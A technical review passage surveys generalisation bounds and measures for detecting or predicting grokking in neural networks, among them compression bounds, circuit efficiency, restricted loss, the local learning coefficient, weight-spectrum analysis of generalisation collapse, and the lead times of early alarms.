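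The change of unit also changes what the bound covers. It applies to contexts from the training text, with the next token drawn afresh, and not to new contexts. This resembles Efron's setting of new labels for old inputs, except that many words can follow the same opening, so a model that had only stored the original continuations would do badly. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, the paper's estimates of the bounded quantity had a correlation of about 98% with the models' accuracy on other tasks. The paper also reports that as models were compressed further, their recall of memorised facts deteriorated faster than their recognition of structured patterns. This contrast can be measured without a bound, and is perhaps more useful for telling memorisation from generalisation.

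*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example that shows how tight such guarantees are. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each weight takes three bits, and there are 20 training tokens per weight. The model's training loss is about 2 nats per token, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of 14%. The bound adds about 1.8 nats to the loss, which lowers the guaranteed probability to around 2%. The guarantee is still far from vacuous, because guessing uniformly would give the correct token a probability of one in 50,000, a loss of 11 nats.

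An allowance of 1.8 nats is still much too coarse to detect a new skill. When the model in the earlier example learned to do sums, its overall loss fell by 0.000023 nats, and the allowance is nearly 80,000 times as large.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, have since found much shorter descriptions by encoding the training process. A student network generates candidate training data from its own predictions, and a teacher network trained on real data selects which candidate the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so the code only needs to record the selections. These take few bits when the two networks make similar predictions. For models trained with 20 tokens per weight, the code comes to around one bit per weight, and the resulting bounds are tighter than those from four-bit storage,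 even if that storage is assumed to lose no accuracy.

In one experiment, they trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the penalty for code length rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound began to worsen. The bound thus predicted, from training quantities alone, that the model would gradually overfit.

The same method would not reveal grokking. Qiu and colleagues note that their code length only grows during training, even if the network discards something it learned. Once a grokking network has fitted its training set, its loss can barely fall further, so the bound can only get worse while held-out accuracy rises from 1% to 100%. The code also describes the student, which is a distilled copy of the teacher and might generalise at a different step.

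Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, raise a more general doubt about compression bounds. They split earlier bounds for image classifiers into two parts, a penalty for complexity and the training error of the compressed network. The penalty hardly changed with the amount of training data, or between handwritten digits and the much harder CIFAR-10 photographs. The training error was large, and it rose towards the test error as the data grew. Most of the bound's apparent accuracy therefore came from errors that compression had introduced. This is a fair objection to using a tight bound to explain why the original network generalises, though the guarantee for the compressed network remains valid.

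### What no measure can do

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no formula can give a uniformly tight estimate, meaning one that is close to the true error for every combination of training algorithm and data source. Its first theorem covers any estimate that depends only on the training set, the trained network and the functions that the network design can represent. If the design can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, and the training set has at most d/2 examples, every such estimate is off by at least about 1/8 in roughly half of the combinations considered.

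A simple case shows where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose d photographs have yes-or-no labels chosen by coin tosses, and an algorithm trained on half of them outputs a network that gets every training label right. If the algorithm always outputs this network, whatever the data, and the network happens to match all the labels, its error is zero. If the algorithm instead picked at random among all the functions that fit the training half, the network is wrong on about half of the unseen photographs, an error of 1/4 overall. The network and the training set are the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from them is also the same and must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

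The uncertainty is greater with 97 possible answers. If a network can represent every way of completing the table, and the answers are random, its accuracy on the missing pairs could be 100% or about 1%. Any single estimate must therefore be wrong by about 50 percentage points or more in one of these two cases.

A measure computed from the training set could still reveal grokking. The argument against it relies on random answers, and a random table has no short description. If 2,820 randomly chosen entries all agree with a 100-bit rule, coincidence is very unlikely, and the compression bound rightly certifies the network. The theorem rules out a measure that is accurate in every case, so a valid bound that certifies simple networks must give pessimistic results for some complicated ones that generalise. With such a bound, the absence of a certificate is much weaker evidence than its presence.

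According to Gastpar and colleagues, the theorem arguably covers bounds based on several measures of weight size, on sharpness and on some forms of compression. They acknowledge that other researchers may disagree, or may not care about uniform tightness if a bound works on the tasks that interest them.

Knowing the training algorithm makes the error easier to estimate in some cases. If the algorithm always outputs the same network, for example, its training examples serve as a fresh test. But a second theorem shows that an algorithm that performs well on a suitably rich family of tasks cannot also have an error that is easy to estimate on all data sources. One illustration uses functions that multiply each of d inputs by a fixed coefficient and add up the results modulo a prime q. Two different functions of this kind agree on only 1/q of all inputs, so a learner that picks the wrong one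 is wrong almost everywhere. With q = 11 and fewer examples than coefficients, no estimate for the algorithms in question comes within 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Addition modulo 97 belongs to this family, with two inputs and both coefficients equal to 1. A researcher who could assume that the task belongs to the family would need only two suitable training sums to work out the coefficients, and the training data would then determine every missing entry. Gastpar and colleagues recommend making such assumptions explicit by stating the data sources, or the restrictions on the algorithm, for which a bound is supposed to be tight. Li and colleagues' bound, for example, is based on routing in mixture-of-experts models and is tied to that kind of network. These assumptions need support from outside the training set, such as knowledge of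 the task or experience with similar ones.

### Large comparisons of finished networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) sought experience of that sort in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven features of training, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay, with three options for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 image classifiers for CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01, then computed more than 40 measures. They compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error.

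Their score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed ranking. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 74% |
| Path norm (weights multiplied along each route through the network) | 0.37 | 69% |
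| Variation of the gradient between batches at the end of training | 0.31 | 66% |
| Training loss | 0.15 | 57% |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 54% |
| Bound based on the largest stretching factor of each layer | −0.54 | 23% |
| The true gap with random noise of 2 percentage points added | 0.71 | 86% |

The most striking result is a published bound that put 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Surprisingly, networks that took more steps to bring their loss down to 0.1 also tended to generalise better, whereas in the random-label experiments of 2016 slower fitting went with worse generalisation. Slow fitting can therefore go with better or worse generalisation, depending on whether the training settings or the labels caused it.

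The averages hide cases in which the measures fail. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) ran a similar comparison with 24 measures and about 1.6 million rankings, but looked at the worst case. They took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two against three, and trained ten networks for each setting. After discarding differences within the noise, they checked how often each measure predicted which setting generalised better. Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

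Most measures did well when the size of the training set changed and badly when depth or width changed. A measure's worst result matters to someone without held-out data, who can't tell whether the measure will fail on their own network. It is a harsh standard, though, because some measures did well on a large majority of the comparisons.

Zhang and Louis found similar problems after smaller changes. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, on pictures of clothing and altered only the learning rate or the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Test error stayed similar, but the path norm, second in the table above, changed by several orders of magnitude, and in some cases its trend with training set size reversed. They propose that anyone who introduces a measure should report such checks.

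### Why dating a change is a different problem

Almost every network in these comparisons has finished training. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) includes different stages of training among its conditions, but the two best-known studies rank networks that have all fitted their data. Jiang and colleagues trained every network to the same final training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the ranking.

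Within a single run, correlation is a much weaker test. Held-out accuracy in a grokking run is low early on and high later, so anything that rises throughout training will correlate with it. The number of training steps, for example, ranks every checkpoint before the transition below every checkpoint after it, but gives no information about when the network generalised. A useful measure must change at the right time and must not change in the same way in runs that never generalise.

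Zhang and Louis show that a measure can change for reasons unrelated to generalisation. They tracked the path norm after training accuracy had reached 100%, the period in which grokking occurs. The norm slowly declined when the optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with momentum but kept rising with Adam at the same learning rate, although generalisation was comparable in the two runs. They suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the network's outputs after the answers are settled, which inflates the path norm without making the network better or worse.

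They also proved that the size of the weights can be almost arbitrary in some networks. Many designs contain layers that rescale the internal signals, so multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. In such a network, a run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay is exactly equivalent to one in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies. The two runs give the same predictions at every step, but the weights in the second may become orders of magnitude larger. A detector that triggers when the weights shrink to 75% of an earlier value could therefore trigger only in the first run, although both generalise at the same moment.

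Zhang and Louis prefer a bound based on the probability that random weights would fit the training set. The bound separated easy from hard datasets and followed the effect of adding data. But it depends only on the network design and the training examples, so it has the same value at every checkpoint of a run. It might help predict whether a network will generalise, but it cannot show when the network will start to.

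Detecting when a network starts to generalise is easier in one respect than ranking finished networks by how well they generalise. The design, data and optimiser stay fixed during a run, so the differences that distorted the measures in the large comparisons are absent, and a measure only has to be comparable with its own earlier values. For example, the size of the weights ranked finished networks little better than chance, but it could still drop at the right moment in a run where weight decay drives the change from memorising to generalising.

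## Small networks: internal measures that follow the transition

Once a grokking network has fitted its training set, its training loss stays close to zero, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of steps. The weights keep moving during that time, partly because the loss never quite reaches zero. Without this movement, no measure could detect an approaching change. A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. With 97 possible answers, if the correct one leads all the others by 10 points, the loss is about 0.004. A lead of 15 points cuts it to about 0.00003. Training accuracy is 100% either way, but training keeps widening the lead, which normally takes larger weights.

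Weight decay pushes in the opposite direction. Training with it in effect minimises

$$\text{training loss}+\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the norm $\lVert w\rVert$ is the total size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and η sets the strength of the decay. The second term can still be large when the loss is nearly zero. Training can then lower the total by moving towards smaller weights that give the same answers.

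### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of grokking on this trade-off. In this account, two circuits form inside the network, one that memorises and one that generalises, and either could fit the training set by itself. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. If the memorising circuit needs twice the norm to produce the same logits, its penalty is four times as large. The network memorises first only because the generalising circuit takes longer to learn. The generalising circuit is more efficient, so training gradually strengthens it and shrinks the other, and held-out accuracy jumps when it contributes more to the logits than the memorising circuit does.

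To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a toy model from two fixed lookup tables. Both were right on the training examples, but on the held-out examples the first was right and the second was confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table. Held-out loss fell late when the first table needed smaller weights than the second but strengthened more slowly. It never fell when the first table needed larger weights, and it fell without delay when both tables strengthened at the same speed.

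The toy model assumes that generalising is more efficient than memorising, and the argument for this depends on the size of the training set. A circuit that adds modulo 113 already gives the right answer to any new sum, so it doesn't need larger weights when the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to change for almost every new example and needs larger weights to hold them all. Memorising should therefore be more efficient with a handful of examples and generalising with many, so there should be a critical size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them on small transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113.

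They predicted that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalising does not. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels. For generalisation, they trained on large datasets and kept only the networks in which the known circuit for modular addition accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, as predicted, and the generalising networks did not. However, results varied widely between runs, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

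The next two predictions concern a network that has already generalised. If training continues on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising needs smaller weights than generalising does, so the network should stop generalising. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. They expected final held-out accuracy to drop sharply around one subset size, and they expected the strength of weight decay not to matter, since it penalises the memorising and generalising circuits by the same rule. Both predictions held. Accuracy fell from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

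Finally, a network near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it, since the network could also end up with only one circuit. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six finished only partly generalised, one at 83% held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

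Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results because the theory predicted both a new effect and a setting that would not influence it. But the account is incomplete, because networks can grok without any weight decay, as the original division run did. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits in a similar way, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also expect a less sudden change in realistic models, where many circuits would have efficiencies between those of the memorising and generalising circuits.

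If the account is right, the generalising circuit should grow while the loss is flat, the memorising circuit should fade, and the weights should shrink, all before or during the jump.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed the generalising circuit directly, after working out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two rotations, and going past 112 brings the result back to the start, as the remainder rule requires. The logit for a candidate answer c is approximately

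$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight given to frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer would always score 99.8% as high as the right one. Waves of several frequencies all peak together only at the right answer. The main network in the paper used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

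To confirm this, Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from the logits except the waves of these five key frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, so the deleted parts had been interfering slightly with the network's predictions. When they instead removed the ten corresponding directions from the activity of the last hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly.

They used the same edits to define two measures that can be tracked through training. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything but the key frequencies, so it measures how well the circular method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network does without that method. This second deletion should barely affect a network that has only memorised, because its answers do not depend on a few particular frequencies.

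The network trained on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 passes, with weight decay. It memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, training loss and held-out loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the circular method even for sums it had already memorised. Held-out loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorised answers. The jump in accuracy therefore came after the generalising circuit had formed, which broadly fits the efficiency account.

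This is the best evidence that a flat loss curve can hide steady progress. But both losses have serious drawbacks as training-set measures, because they require knowing that the task is modular addition and that waves are the right way to analyse it. They also require the key frequencies, which may differ between runs. Nanda and colleagues read these from the finished network, so the losses are suited to studying a run after it ends. Excluded loss is scored only on training examples, but computing it requires a Fourier transform of the network's outputs for all 12,769 pairs, including the held-out ones.

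A related measure requires less hindsight, because one must know that frequencies matter but not which ones. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to compute how unevenly the input layer's weights are spread over all possible frequencies. The coefficient rose sharply only during the final clean-up, at roughly the same time as held-out accuracy. They acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. A retest in 2026 examined how much warning restricted loss gives on new runs.

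### Sparse subnetworks

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) used a measure that does not require knowing the rule. The network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The inputs were strings of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of the numbers at three fixed positions, which the network had to learn from 1,000 examples.

At each checkpoint, one study ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them in that order, smallest first. It recorded the smallest number of neurons that still reproduced the full network's prediction on every input in a given set. For the training set, this calculation needs only the weights and the inputs, not the labels. The count fell by orders of magnitude as the network began to generalise. In five runs it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

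These numbers fit the task. Three values of ±1 have eight combinations, so eight neurons can each recognise one, and Merrill and colleagues found a smaller design with six. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training did not produce it, so the network became much simpler but not as simple as possible.

The neuron count dropped at the same time as held-out loss, not before it. The neurons that remained at the end began to grow slightly earlier, while most of the others shrank, which fits the idea of two competing circuits. But Merrill and colleagues could identify those neurons only because they knew which ones remained at the end.

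The measure may also depend on the task more than its definition suggests. A product of three numbers needs very few neurons. In Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition, 433 of the 512 hidden neurons each followed a single frequency closely, so the general solution used few frequencies but most of the neurons. A count of active neurons would probably not have fallen sharply there. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't easily tell whether a general solution will be sparse in neurons, in frequencies or in some other terms.

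### Total size of the weights

The norm takes the least computation of these measures. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the generalising circuit formed, then sharply during the clean-up, as the efficiency account predicts.

This pattern depends on weight decay. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits without weight decay. The network generalised late, but its norm rose throughout, so a fall in the norm is not necessary for generalisation. It may not be sufficient either, since weight decay can also shrink the weights of a memorising network if they are larger than it needs.

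Merrill and colleagues' results suggest another reason the norm is a crude measure. During the transition, a few neurons grew rapidly while hundreds shrank. The norm combines these opposite changes into one total, so it could rise, fall or barely change depending on how many neurons grow and how many shrink.

### Compressed size

A general solution may be simple in ways the norm doesn't measure, for instance because its weights follow a repetitive pattern. Compression can in principle detect any regularity. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured how small a file the network could be compressed into at each checkpoint while still working.

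Simply compressing the saved weights doesn't work well. Most of the digits in the weights are noise left over from the random starting point and the randomness of training, and noise does not compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore removed detail that makes little difference to the network's performance on the training set, as follows:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler approximation built from fewer independent patterns.
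2. Round the remaining numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a fixed tolerance, and discard the attempt if it has not stayed within it.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, a standard program, and record the file size.

An automatic search repeats this with different amounts of simplification and rounding and keeps the smallest valid file. The main experiments used a tolerance of 1 nat. For a network with almost no training loss, this means the copy's typical probability for the correct answer can be as low as 37%, so the file describes a rough version of the network. Other tolerances gave a similar pattern of results.

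One study trained transformers on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division modulo 113, with 20 or 30% of each operation's table in the training set. The networks' compressed size rose while they memorised, peaked, and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation kept a high compressed size and never generalised. We would hope to see this rise and fall in a training-set measure, and compressed size is calculated from only the weights and the training examples.

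However, the main curves come from networks trained with DeMoss and colleagues' own regulariser, which adds noise to the weights and penalises matrices with many independent patterns. Both make a network easier to round and simplify, so the regulariser may cause some of the fall in file size whether or not the network generalises. The unregularised networks are not a good control, because they also failed to generalise. A better control would be a regularised network trained on random labels. If its compressed size also rose and fell, the measure would be detecting regularisation.

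The result also depends on how good the compressor is. With rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall did not appear in networks trained on addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay. With bzip2 alone, the curve was nearly flat.

Even with the full procedure, the files were too large for a compression bound to prove anything about held-out accuracy. With 20% of the table in the training set, they would have to be smaller than about 7,400 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. The file size can fall during training because the procedure compresses each checkpoint afresh, whereas the code length of requential coding can only grow. File size may therefore be more useful for noticing a change than for proving that the network generalises.

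### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures simplicity without producing a file. It roughly counts the directions in weight space that affect the loss near the network's current weights. It comes from Watanabe's singular learning theory, which also produced WAIC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to individual trained networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

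Consider a network with only two weights, whose loss near its best setting is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so cutting ε to a hundredth cuts the area to a hundredth. If the second weight has no effect and the loss is just $w_1^2$, the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the same cut reduces the area only to a tenth. The coefficient λ is the exponent in this relationship, 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. In general, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves, for small ε, like

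$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that exceeds 1 in some cases where flat directions cross. If all d weights matter independently, λ is d/2, half the number of weights. Neural networks have lower values because many changes to their weights cancel out or have no effect. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a low coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, so the solution is less complex than its number of weights suggests.

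Bayesian theory links the coefficient λ to generalisation. If solutions a and b fit n training examples equally well and b has the lower coefficient, then in theory the region around b receives more probability, by a factor of about $n^{\lambda_a-\lambda_b}$ when n is large. With 2,820 examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes the region around b about 2,820 times as probable. The coefficient also governs the expected error of a Bayesian average on new examples.

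Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with thousands of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. A program starts from the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the training loss, adds random noise, and includes a pull back towards $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss along this walk, multiplied by a constant:

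$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $L_n$ is the training loss, and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the random steps. For a bowl-shaped loss and a weak pull, each direction in which the loss rises adds ½ on average, and flat directions add nothing. The estimate therefore gives the correct values for the two-weight examples, 1 and ½. The definition uses the expected loss over all possible examples, but the estimate uses the loss on the training set, so it needs no held-out data.

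In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the estimate through grokking on addition modulo 53. They trained a two-layer network, with 1,024 hidden neurons that square their inputs, from 100 random starts. After training accuracy had reached its maximum, the average coefficient rose to a peak, then declined as held-out accuracy increased sharply. They also varied the modulus, the network's width and the training settings. They note that a 2023 project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had reported similar results on modular addition.

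The averages over 100 runs make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one run, but they do not show whether someone could recognise the peak in a single noisy curve during training. Cullen and colleagues also caution that the Bayesian argument concerns which solution is preferable as the amount of data grows, whereas in grokking the data are fixed and the weights change over time. The argument therefore explains why a simpler solution might eventually prevail, but does not predict when that would happen.

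Their formulas for this kind of network do not predict the measured fall either. With a modulus of 53 and 1,024 neurons, the formula for a memorising solution gives a coefficient between about 2,800 and 27,100, while the formula for a typical generalising solution gives about 80,900. The two are hard to compare, because the memorising formula assumes a frozen hidden layer and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues add that the generalising value will be lower if the solution uses fewer distinct neurons, but it would drop below 27,100 only with fewer than 344 of the 1,024.

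In theory, the coefficient has the advantage that its true value stays the same when the weights are rescaled or otherwise smoothly re-expressed. Measures of weight size and sharpness can change, which Zhang and Louis showed to be a serious problem. Cullen and colleagues compared the coefficient with a standard estimate of the total curvature of the loss, which is one measure of sharpness. The two moved together until the network had generalised, after which the coefficient kept falling and the curvature rose. Up to the transition, the curvature estimate would have given much the same information with less computation.

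Estimating the coefficient takes some skill. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls it "extremely non-trivial" and tunes the sampler for stability. The strength of the pull towards the trained weights is especially important. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), it must let the walk explore the whole region around the solution but keep it out of neighbouring regions. Because the pull depends on ordinary distance between weights, the estimate also loses some of the coefficient's invariance to rescaling.

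To estimate the coefficient for a small network on addition modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) searched a grid of 25 combinations of settings, then drew 500 samples from two separate walks for each estimate. It used nβ = 2, whereas the usual theoretical choice, β = 1/log n, would have given about 160 for the 1,124 training sums. Estimates from different studies are therefore not on a common scale, and only changes within a run with fixed settings mean much. The walks also need many passes through the data to settle, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), so repeating them at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Researchers have nevertheless used the coefficient to divide the training of small language models into stages.

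### Generalisation that collapses later

All these measures concern when generalisation arrives, but Prakash and Martin found that it can also disappear, with no change in the training data and no drop in training accuracy. They trained a three-layer network with 200 neurons in each hidden layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 100 of each digit. To produce grokking, they multiplied the starting weights by eight, as in earlier experiments on digits. They used no weight decay and trained for ten million steps, or two million passes through the training set.

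Training accuracy was perfect by step 100,000. Held-out accuracy then climbed to its maximum at about one million steps, but fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy remained perfect. Prakash and Martin call this decline anti-grokking. It differs from ungrokking, which requires a smaller training set and which the efficiency account explains through weight decay.

They tracked the run with WeightWatcher, a program by Martin that examines only the weight matrices. It multiplies each matrix by its transpose and computes the eigenvalues of the result, which show how strongly the weights are organised along different directions. In trained networks the large eigenvalues often follow a power law, in which the number of eigenvalues of size x falls off roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$. A lower exponent α means more very large eigenvalues, and so stronger correlations between weights. In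 the theory behind the program, an α above 5 or 6 indicates nearly random weights, 2 is ideal, and anything below 2 is a sign of overfitting.

The second signal is what Prakash and Martin call a correlation trap. The program shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should then stay within limits known from random matrix theory. If one lies far outside these limits, the cause must be the values themselves, such as a few enormous weights. One weight in the first layer did reach −14.8 after the collapse, well outside the earlier range.

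*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, a 2026 extension by the same two researchers, repeated the analysis on a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. These are the results of both experiments, with averages where the papers report them:

| Measure | Memorising | Generalising | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Digits: α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
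| Digits: traps, first layer | 0 | 0 or 1 | 7.5 |
| Digits: traps, second layer | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Modular addition: held-out accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Modular addition: α, mean of eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition: traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

On the digits, α separated all three periods. Prakash and Martin compared it with four other measures. The norm of the weights rose throughout, so its rise did not distinguish improvement from collapse. Activation sparsity, the share of neurons whose activity is below a threshold, also kept rising. Its curve bent slightly near the peak in accuracy, but it did the same in a run with weight decay where accuracy then stayed high. Absolute weight entropy, a measure of how the sizes of the weights are spread, fell sharply during the collapse, although earlier work had linked a sharp fall to generalisation. Approximate local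 circuit complexity, which measures how much the network's outputs on the training set change when 10% of the weights are set to zero, stayed low.

The comparison is a little too favourable to α. In another run in the 2026 paper, with the starting weights multiplied by four, the norm was about the same before and after the network generalised (17.5 and 16.8), then averaged 27.6 after the collapse. The norm therefore also signalled the collapse in this run, though nobody could have known in advance how large an increase should count as a warning.

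The exponent α was less useful on modular addition, where it averaged 3.9 after the collapse, close to its value of 4.1 before the network generalised. An alarm set to go off when α fell below 2 would have missed the collapse. Prakash and Martin attribute the high values to distortion by the traps and say that α may be unreliable in this period. By 2026 they had made traps the main signal and α the secondary one.

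They also revised its timing. In 2025 they described the fall below 2 on the digits as preceding and coinciding with the drop in accuracy. In the 2026 paper, the fall comes just after accuracy drops, so it can confirm a collapse but not warn of one.

Traps have performed better, since their number rose in both experiments, but the reported counts at peak accuracy conflict. The 2025 paper's table lists one trap in each layer, its text says there were none, and the 2026 paper lists zero. If the earlier table is right, the count in the second layer did not change during the collapse. Traps also appeared in the digit network trained with weight decay, two in the first layer and one in the second, although its held-out accuracy declined only slightly. A trap therefore indicates unusual weights, but not how much generalisation the network has lost.

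For modular addition, the frequencies used in the circular method show what changes inside the network during the collapse. An analysis of one checkpoint from each period found the same three pairs of frequencies dominant in the input layer. Their combined share of the layer's energy was 28% during memorisation, 89% during generalisation and 12% after the collapse. The corresponding waves were still present in the outputs after the collapse, and stronger than at either earlier checkpoint, so the network had not simply returned to its memorised solution. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* describes the result as catastrophic forgetting. But its statement that accuracy returns to chance is too strong, since chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for modular addition.

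No independent replication seems to have appeared. Both papers are by Prakash and Martin, who proposed the effect, and one of them wrote the measuring program. In the 2025 paper they call for tests on other network designs, datasets and optimisers. In the 2026 paper they extend the diagnosis to two OpenAI language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in which an unusual number of layers have an α below 2. They suggest that this may harm the models in unpredictable ways, but they do not show that either model generalises worse because of it, so those layers might equally well be false alarms.

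## Small networks: can the transition be predicted in advance?

A measure can follow generalisation closely and still give no warning of it. To use one as an alarm, a researcher fixes a rule beforehand, such as "the weights have shrunk to 75% of their size at step 3,000", and notes when a run first meets it. The lead time is

$$\text{lead time}=t_{\text{onset}}-t_{\text{alarm}},$$

which is negative if the alarm goes off after the onset of generalisation. A long lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of runs that never generalise in which the alarm goes off anyway. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would catch every network that later generalised, with the longest possible lead. It would also be worthless.

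### Which runs will generalise?

Whether a network groks depends on settings such as the learning rate and weight decay, and testing one combination can take a very long run. In an early attempt at prediction, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked in the first few hundred steps for a sign that a run would not grok, so that they could abandon it.

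In one study, researchers trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 and on the composition of permutations of five objects, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Using only the training loss from the first 400 steps of each run, they filtered out the smooth trend and computed the energy of the remaining oscillations. They plotted this energy for every combination of settings next to the held-out accuracy after 10,000 steps, and the two maps looked alike. Their explanation is that the loss surface is steep in a few directions and almost flat in the rest, so training bounces across the steep directions while it slowly moves towards the generalising solution.

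The similarity between the two maps is still some way from a forecast, because Notsawo and colleagues set no threshold and did not count right and wrong predictions. The maps may also look alike only because the learning rate and weight decay affect both oscillation and generalisation. Anyone training a network already knows those two settings and might predict the outcome equally well from them, without the loss curve. A better test would compare runs that share their settings and differ only in their random starting weights.

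The outcome they predicted is also uncertain, because they stopped some unsuccessful runs 1,000 steps after the point where they expected generalisation, and they acknowledge that such a run might still have generalised later. The oscillations were meant to indicate only whether a network would generalise, not when.

### How far ahead the alarm goes off

Golwala's distance ratio, which reflects how cleanly the network separates the answer classes, is meant to give the timing of the transition. Its alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala tested it on multiplication modulo 97 from eight random starts, alongside the alarm based on the size of the weights and another based on a running average of the gradient. Golwala then did a single run with a larger network on the reorderings of five objects.

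| Signal | Lead in eight multiplication runs (mean ± standard deviation) | Early alarms | Lead in the run on reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 950 ± 250 steps | 8 of 8 | 14,800 steps |
| Size of the weights | −450 ± 200 steps | 0 of 8 | 12,600 steps |
| Running average of the gradient | −1,862 ± 3,532 steps | 3 of 8 | 12,500 steps |

The multiplication networks generalised at step 5,100 on average, so the ratio's lead was nearly a fifth of that time, and it was never shorter than 500 steps. But computing the ratio requires labelled held-out pairs, and anyone who has those can measure held-out accuracy directly. Golwala reports no test of a version computed on the training set. Such a version might signal the transition as soon as memorisation is complete, because the network may already sort its training examples into neat clusters by then.

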